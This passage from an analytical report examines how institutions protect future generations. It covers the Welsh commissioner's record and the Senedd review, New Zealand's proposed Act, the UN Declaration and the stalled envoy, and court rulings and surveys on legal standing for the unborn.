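Walker gave his own account of the office's influence in *Cymru Can* (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2026), a July 2026 briefing for new ministers. Public bodies have adopted 22 percent of the 50 recommendations in his 2025 report and accepted another 30 percent. All 13 boards that bring together local services are now assessing climate risks, up from about half before the report. The number of public bodies supporting his recommendation on the Real Living Wage, a voluntary rate above the legal minimum, has risen by 38 percent to 27.

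These figures show cooperation, but some bodies might have done the same things without being asked. The figures also combine measures that help different people, such as planning for a changed climate, which can protect people born decades from now, and a higher wage, which mainly helps people working today.

According to Walker's briefing, national results for 2025 were mixed. Some environmental measures improved and certain pay gaps narrowed, but healthy life expectancy fell and many goals remained off track. The pandemic, Brexit and the rising cost of living also affected Wales over the decade, so these trends don't show that the Act failed, though they make it hard to argue that it has already transformed the country.

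Crompton's audits offer more direct evidence because they examine how organisations behave. In 2025 he reported that the Act was influencing long-term planning and everyday decisions, but "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". Some bodies gave it little or no explicit thought. Several witnesses told the committee that the Act had produced more paperwork than change. The Vale of Glamorgan Council said local boards spend nearly half of each five-year cycle preparing an assessment and a plan.

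A dispute over preventive spending shows that recommendations can do little when the government firmly refuses them. Walker wanted the government to ring-fence money for prevention and increase it over time. Crompton suggested other ways to encourage such spending that need not involve ring-fencing. The government rejected both recommendations, arguing that ring-fencing would reduce local control of budgets and that prevention was too hard to separate from other spending. The committee rejected the second argument and noted that Crompton's proposal could restrict budgets less. Ministers gave reasons for their refusal, as a guardian's hard power is meant to ensure, but did not change the policy.

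### Has anyone enforced the Act in court?

Environmental groups told the committee that nobody had successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision. Food Sense Wales, which campaigns for better food policy, mentioned failed attempts to use it against fast-food outlets. In 2019 the High Court refused to allow a challenge under the Act to the closure of Cymer Afan school. The judge treated the well-being duty as a general aspiration that individuals could not enforce.

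Caer Smyth, a legal scholar at Cardiff University, thinks that some narrower duties could still support a case. Public bodies must take account of the five ways of working and of ministers' guidance. A claimant could argue that a council had ignored them, much as people already challenge projects over faulty environmental assessments. But a win might only oblige the council to decide again, and it could reach the same result after taking them into account.

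Hutt told the committee that the lack of individual rights was an "intentional policy choice". The Act was meant to change how officials think, and several health bodies and councils feared that stricter enforcement would make organisations focus on avoiding legal trouble instead of cooperating. That fear is reasonable, but it applies less to organisations that already ignore the Act, because they are cooperating little now.

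### The Senedd committee's verdict

The committee published its report on 16 March 2026, after hearing from officials, campaigners and nearly 350 citizens. Its members, who came from four parties, called the Act radical and necessary, but found that public bodies had put it into practice too slowly and still favoured short-term fixes when money was tight. Few citizens had heard of the Act, which leaves the commissioner with few voters to defend the office. Many felt that public bodies ignored their views. One said of the local council: "They only listen when it's about something minor, like picking benches for a park."

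Among the committee's eight recommendations, four would do most to change the Act or the office:

- the next government should review the Act quickly, with draft findings by June 2027 and changes in force before the 2030 election;
- it should repeat, by the end of 2029, the national conversation that helped shape the Act in 2014;
- it should consider letting the commissioner start legal challenges against decisions that are contrary to the Act's principles and goals;
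- it should consider giving the Senedd, instead of ministers, responsibility for appointing and funding the commissioner.

In the Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026), Jenny Rathbone, who chaired the committee, asked the next government to give the Act "real teeth". The committee's report is more cautious. Members worried that too much enforcement would damage the commissioner's relationship with public bodies, and they had heard from two academics about what happened to Israel's commissioner. They chose the right to sue as a gradual step, though it is one of the strongest powers any guardian of future generations has held.

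Such a right would be hard to use if it covered the goals as well as the procedures. Supporters of the M4 relief road could say that it served "a prosperous Wales", and opponents that it harmed "a resilient Wales". A judge would have to decide which goal mattered more, a choice that voters normally leave to politicians. A right limited to the five ways of working would avoid much of this. The change in funding also matters, because a commissioner is less likely to sue ministers who set the office's budget.

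Walker welcomed the report. In the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *The people of Wales must help shape the next chapter*, he said the Act needed "the legal strength required to deliver real change" and called for a Senedd committee for the future. He had earlier told the inquiry that any new enforcement should preserve the Act's emphasis on encouragement.

The outgoing Labour government was less willing to change the law. In December 2025, before the report appeared, Hutt told the committee that she saw no need for stronger enforcement, and an official confirmed that the government had not considered witnesses' proposals, though Hutt accepted that a full review could look at them. The government left any decision on a formal evaluation until after the election.

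### A new government and a call to pause data centres

The new government appears to favour a review. In his July briefing, Walker offered to help ministers deliver commitments including a pledge by the Welsh nationalist party Plaid Cymru to review the Act and make sure it brings "meaningful, measurable change". That is a better start than the Israeli and Hungarian offices had with later governments. But a review could weaken the commissioner's office as well as strengthen it, and the pledge does not mention a right to sue. Walker also asked ministers for a new response to his 2025 recommendations by 1 November 2026.

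Later that month, Walker took on a more contentious subject, AI data centres. Price (2026), in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*, reported on 21 November that he wanted Wales to stop approving new ones until it had national guidance and safeguards. Shipton (2026), in *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*, reported that the countryside charity CPRW has since backed him. It wants the pause to last until the centres' combined effect on the environment has been fully assessed.

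Walker can publicise this demand but cannot impose it. The Welsh Government had made no known public response by early December. Elsewhere in British politics, Labour's Andy Burnham had already rejected an MP's call for a moratorium in September, arguing that data centres could be a "magnet" for investment (James, 2026, *Burnham rejects call from Labour MP for moratorium on data centres*). Walker's demand will test whether the new ministers tolerate a commissioner who opposes projects that promise investment soon.

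### New Zealand's proposed commissioner

Advocates of a UN envoy for future generations and campaigners for a similar law in New Zealand both cite Wales as a model. The Opportunity Party made a Future Generations Act a main policy in New Zealand's 2026 election. News Wire's *Former MPs urge NZ to pass a Future Generations Act* (2026), an AI-written article that draws on the broadcasters RNZ and 1News, describes the plan. Under it, governments would have to disclose the long-term costs, benefits and risks of major policies and budgets, including the cost of doing nothing. An independent commissioner would serve for five years and run citizens' assemblies to help set national goals.

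The New Zealand design avoids one weakness of the Welsh office, its dependence on ministers. No minister would be responsible for the commissioner, and the budget of about NZ$5 million a year would come through the process that funds parliament's other watchdogs. The Senedd committee wants Wales to move toward a similar arrangement.

Sixteen former lawmakers and heads of public agencies have signed a petition for the law, including the former Labour prime minister Geoffrey Palmer and Christopher Finlayson, a former attorney-general from the centre-right National Party. A poll for the campaigners found 82 percent support for a law requiring governments to consider long-term effects on future generations. It is easy to agree with that in a poll, and the result does not show that people would accept higher taxes or a cancelled project to benefit future generations.

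During the campaign, National's leader, Christopher Luxon, thought the plan sounded like "more waffle", while Labour's leader, Chris Hipkins, was willing to discuss it but doubted that it would change anything. Preliminary results then put Opportunity on course to enter parliament for the first time, with neither main bloc certain of a majority. Luxon, who had ruled out working with the party, met its leader, Qiulae Wong, and called the meeting very constructive. In mid-November the parties were still negotiating, and the proposal's chances depended on how much Opportunity could demand in return for its support.

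## What legal texts, courts and surveys show

Wales and New Zealand have acted through their own parliaments to protect future generations. Governments have also acted together, adopting the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on international cooperation. The declaration defines future generations as "all those generations that do not yet exist, and who will inherit this planet". Tilbury (2026), in *Future Generations in Global Governance*, describes it as the first intergovernmental agreement to enshrine the interests of the unborn, although UNESCO's member states had adopted a declaration on the same subject in 1997.

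### What governments promised at the UN

The Declaration contains 13 pledges on topics such as peace, gender equality, migration, climate and health. Only four of them mention future generations, and a government could claim to be keeping most of the others without changing any policy. The list of actions that follows is more useful, as it commits governments to using foresight and forward-looking impact assessments, measuring progress by more than gross domestic product, and coordinating long-term policy across ministries.

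The Declaration is a political statement and is not legally binding. It has no targets, penalties or complaints body, and governments did not promise to create commissioners or parliamentary committees. The text refers throughout to the "needs and interests" of future generations but never to their rights.

In February 2023, a group of human rights experts adopted the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations. They argued that human rights law already protects people not yet born, because no human rights treaty limits its protection to people now alive. Judges may find that argument persuasive, but it does not bind any government.

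### The envoy nobody has appointed

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed a Special Envoy for Future Generations in 2021. In the Declaration, governments only "take note" of the proposal, a phrase that in UN usage means neither approval nor disapproval. Eco-Business' *The United Nations wants to appoint a special envoy for future generations* therefore wrongly reports that the Declaration "recommended" the appointment.

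Guterres nevertheless expected to fill the post soon. Weeks after the summit, according to Tilbury, one of Guterres's senior officials said the appointment would happen "in the coming weeks". In March 2025, in remarks published by the United Nations, Guterres promised it for "later this year". He asked for $1,062,800 to run the envoy's office in 2026, about 0.029% of the proposed regular budget.

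Then the UN ran short of money. The member states' budget committee rejected the envoy post in June 2025, according to the United Nations University's *How a Special Envoy for Future Generations Could Help Rescue UN80*. When Guterres revised the 2026 budget, he asked most offices to cut 15 to 20 percent, but the United Nations budget tables show that the envoy's office lost all its funding. That December, in the UN General Assembly resolution *Questions relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025), governments asked him to avoid "the proliferation of high-level posts" by giving new functions to existing officials, a request that makes a new envoy harder to justify.

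The UN's page on this commitment, *Paragraph 32(a)*, lists the envoy's terms of reference as complete and the appointment as "temporarily on hold". Tilbury found no change in August 2026. Guterres leaves office at the end of the year, so the decision will probably fall to his successor. The loss is easy to exaggerate, because the envoy would have had only soft power, but without one the work of reminding governments about the Declaration is spread thinly.

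Some of it has gone ahead. Jamaica and the Netherlands have convened a group of governments that presses for implementation, and Guterres's office is responsible for setting up a network of contacts across UN agencies. The United Nations' *Spearheading the Pact Implementation* describes a $525,252 project that the office has for the second half of 2026, but that money covers the whole Pact.

In March 2026 the European Commission adopted a Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness as its contribution to the Pact. It includes more use of foresight and an index of inequality between generations. One of its main tools, the Youth Check, covers the effects of proposals on young people but not on people who are not yet born.

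Governments will review the Declaration at a high-level meeting during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2028, with a report from the Secretary-General. They will assess their own performance, and those that have done little will face no penalty.

### Future generations in constitutions

National constitutions have more legal force. *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (Martínez and Winter, 2022) cites research by Renan Araújo and Leonie Koessler, who found that roughly a third of constitutions in force mention future generations. Araújo and Koessler later put the figure at 81 of 196, or 41 percent. Most of these clauses concern the environment or natural resources, while 22 percent mention future generations without tying them to another subject.

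Mentioning future generations in a constitution may have little effect. Some clauses appear only in a preamble, and others state an aim that nobody can enforce. *Protecting Future People's Future* (2024) contrasts the record number of constitutions that mention future generations with promises that remain unfulfilled. However, Germany's Constitutional Court used a clause on future generations in 2021 to make parliament rewrite a climate law. It is therefore too sweeping to say that even strong constitutional protections are not enforced, as Riley Harris does in a summary of Martínez and Winter's survey of legal academics.

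### Why the unborn cannot easily sue

Courts normally hear a claim only from someone with legal standing, and the usual tests for standing suit people who already exist. US federal courts apply these tests strictly, requiring a claimant to show an injury, a link between that injury and the defendant's conduct, and a remedy the court can provide.

A claimant usually has to show an injury that is actual or imminent and that affects them personally. A living person can therefore ask a court to prevent harm that will soon affect them. Someone who will be born in 2120 has not been injured yet, and a flood a century away is unlikely to count as imminent.

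Causation is difficult to prove even for living victims of climate change. Two centuries of emissions from many countries will have contributed to a flood in 2120, and one power station's share will be very small. The non-identity problem complicates claims further, because a different policy might have led to different people being born.

The third test is whether a court can remedy the harm. A court cannot award damages to people who do not yet exist, so it would have to order someone to act now. Ordering one government to cut emissions may not prevent the flood, and enforcing the order could require a judge to supervise energy policy for decades.

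*Juliana v. United States* shows how much the last test can matter. Twenty-one young Americans brought the case in 2015, joined by the climate scientist James Hansen as guardian for future generations. In 2020 an appeals court accepted that some of the young plaintiffs had shown injury and causation. It still dismissed the case, by two votes to one, because the majority thought judges had no power to order and oversee the plan the plaintiffs wanted.

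The Environmental Law Institute's *Protecting Future Generations* cites UN reports saying that standing is less of a barrier in developing countries than in the United States. A legislature can avoid this barrier by giving an official the right to sue, as Hungary did with its first ombudsman. The official then doesn't need to prove a personal injury.

Many lawsuits described as cases for future generations concern the claimants' own lives. A sixteen-year-old who argues that weak climate policy will restrict her freedom at forty is suing for herself. If she wins, people born in 2120 may benefit too, but only where their interests match hers. A claim on behalf of the unborn would instead ask the court to protect them even where no living claimant would gain.

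The Environmental Law Institute counts the Philippines and Pakistan among a handful of countries whose courts have granted standing to future generations, while Harris writes that future generations have never been allowed to sue. The two accounts differ because living people brought the cases on the Institute's list, and some courts let them speak for the unborn as well. No court on the list heard a case in which the unborn were the only claimants.

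### Four rulings

The Philippine case, *Oposa v. Factoran*, comes closest to a claim for the unborn. Children, acting through their parents and joined by an environmental organisation, asked the courts to cancel every timber licence in the country. They said that about 850,000 hectares of old-growth forest remained and that the government had licensed logging on 3.89 million hectares. A trial judge dismissed the case, but in 1993 the Supreme Court revived it and held that the children could sue "for themselves, for others of their generation and for the succeeding generations". The court based this on the constitutional right to a healthy environment and on each generation's responsibility to the next.

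The court sent the case back for trial without cancelling any licences, and the plaintiffs did not pursue it to a judgment. The legal scholar Dante Gatmaytan called the ruling a "Pyrrhic victory" in a 2003 article. The children had their own stake in the forests, so the case could have gone ahead on their behalf alone. The ruling's clearest legacy is a Philippine court rule that, since 2010, has let any citizen bring an environmental case on behalf of others, including "generations yet unborn".

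Justice Marvic Leonen set out the risks of that openness in a separate opinion in 2015. He argued that nobody can know the true interests of future generations, and that a badly argued case brought in their name might prevent someone else from bringing a better one later. Karnein's worry about unauthorised representatives therefore applies to plaintiffs as well as commissioners, and a court judgment can be harder to undo than a commissioner's advice.

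In Colombia, 25 children and young adults sued the government in 2018 for failing to stop deforestation in the Amazon. They relied mainly on their own rights to life, health and a healthy environment. The Supreme Court ruled for them that April, reasoning that the protection of fundamental rights extends to the unborn. It also declared the Colombian Amazon a holder of rights. The court gave the government four months to produce an action plan and five months to draw up an "intergenerational pact" with the plaintiffs, scientists and affected communities.

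A year later Dejusticia, the organisation that supported the plaintiffs, reported that the government had not complied with the orders. The judges had gone further for future generations than their Philippine counterparts, but they could not provide the police, land records and local cooperation needed to stop illegal clearing in a remote forest.

Germany's Constitutional Court gave less recognition to the unborn, but its ruling achieved more. Young people from Germany, Bangladesh and Nepal challenged a 2019 law that required a 55 percent cut in emissions by 2030, compared with 1990, but specified little about the years after that. The court used an expert estimate that Germany could emit about 6.7 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020, of which the law would have left less than 1 billion for the years after 2030. Later governments might then have had to restrict travel, heating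 and industry severely, and the younger German claimants would have lived under those restrictions.

In March 2021 the court held that the law threatened those claimants' future freedom and ordered parliament to set targets for the period after 2030. It said explicitly that people not yet born do not hold fundamental rights now. The state has a duty to protect them, partly because Article 20a of the constitution refers to its "responsibility toward future generations", but nobody can sue on their behalf. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target to 65 percent and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. In 2024 a later parliament loosened the rules for individual sectors, such as transport, but kept the overall targets.

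Cheong (2025), in *Bending the Arc of Law*, identifies two strategies that fit the German ruling: reinterpreting existing rights and applying a constitutional clause on future generations. Together, they let a court protect later generations without deciding whether people who do not yet exist can have rights.

The International Court of Justice issued the fourth ruling in July 2025, at the request of the UN General Assembly. Law students in the Pacific had started the campaign for it, and Vanuatu led the effort at the UN. The Assembly asked what duties states have to protect the climate, and what follows if they cause serious harm, including to people of "present and future generations". The court found that states have binding duties under treaties and general international law, and that a state that breaches them may have to stop the conduct and repair the damage.

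The court treated fairness between generations as a principle that should guide how states interpret and carry out their existing duties, but it did not give future generations a right to sue. It did hold that states owe the duty to protect the climate to the international community as a whole, so a government can complain of a breach without proving that its own country has suffered special harm. This could allow a government to bring a case that would mainly benefit people not yet born, provided the court has jurisdiction. The opinion is advisory, and its effect depends on whether governments and national judges follow it.

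### Should judges decide?

*Litigating for the Future* (Koistinen, 2025) presents lawsuits for future generations as an attempt to counteract "democratic myopia". Judges in many countries do not face re-election, and governments usually obey them even when a ruling is unpopular. This gives courts more power than any surviving guardian has. The Welsh commissioner can only make ministers explain a refusal, whereas a court ruling required the German parliament to change its law.

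The main objection is that judges would be making policy. Climate targets involve choices between jobs, taxes, energy prices and the welfare of later generations, and voters cannot remove a judge who chooses badly. The majority in *Juliana* rejected the young plaintiffs' case largely for this reason.

Defenders of these lawsuits reply that judges are enforcing constitutions and laws that elected politicians adopted. This is convincing for the German case, because the court told parliament to decide how to share the burden after 2030 and left the figures to it. It is less convincing for Colombia, where the judges started a new planning process and dictated its timetable. The difference in results may be due more to the two governments than to the two courts, but a narrow order is easier to obey, and courts can more easily check compliance with it.

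Courts can act only when someone brings a case, and most of the successful claims concern the environment, where constitutions contain provisions that judges can enforce. A plaintiff would probably struggle much more to find a right to invoke against underfunded research or a badly designed pension system. Parliaments can also amend the laws on which judges rely, as Germany's did in 2024.

### What lawyers and the public say they want

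Martínez and Winter asked 516 legal academics at leading universities, mostly in English-speaking countries, to rate from 0 to 100 how much their legal system protects various groups and how much it should. More than 1,000 American adults answered the same questions in a separate survey. In both surveys, respondents wanted the law to protect people in the far future about two and a half to three times as much as they thought it did. The gap was larger than for any other group, including animals and people in other countries. American liberals and conservatives gave broadly similar answers.

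The academics also said whether existing law offers a reasonable basis for giving each group standing in at least some cases:

| Group | Share who saw a reasonable basis |
|---|---|
| People inside the country | 99% |
| People outside the country | 90% |
| The environment | 74% |
| People living up to 100 years from now | 68% |
| Animals | 59% |
| People living more than 100 years from now | 51% |

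These figures are weak evidence that more cases for future generations may succeed, although the Environmental Law Institute takes them as a sign of this. An academic can see a reasonable argument for standing and still expect a judge to reject it. Four in five respondents also described themselves as at least somewhat liberal, and judges may be less sympathetic.

Most of the academics thought the law could protect later generations in practice. In the survey, 74.5 percent agreed that there are predictable and feasible legal ways to influence the world more than a century from now, and 40.9 percent said the same of a thousand years from now. Yet 55 percent thought environmental law could have such an influence that far ahead. Anyone who believes this of environmental law should believe it of law in general, so some answers must have depended on how Martínez and Winter phrased the question.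 Harris also notes that the average constitution lasts only about 17 years, which should lower confidence in the thousand-year forecast.

Martínez and Winter (2023) conclude in *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations* that lawyers and the public already endorse the principle of protecting the long-term future. Their earlier article went further and called it "a democratic mandate". The surveys support the first claim much better than the second. As in the New Zealand poll, respondents did not have to give anything up to agree. They could raise the score for future people without lowering anyone else's, and they wanted more protection for the present generation too.

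A better test would be to describe a specific institution to people, including its powers and cost, and ask whether they would still support it after it had blocked something they wanted. Support for a principle does make it somewhat easier for politicians to justify creating an office, and it suggests that campaigners need not spend most of their time arguing that future people matter. But it may do little to save the office later, as the closure in Israel suggests.
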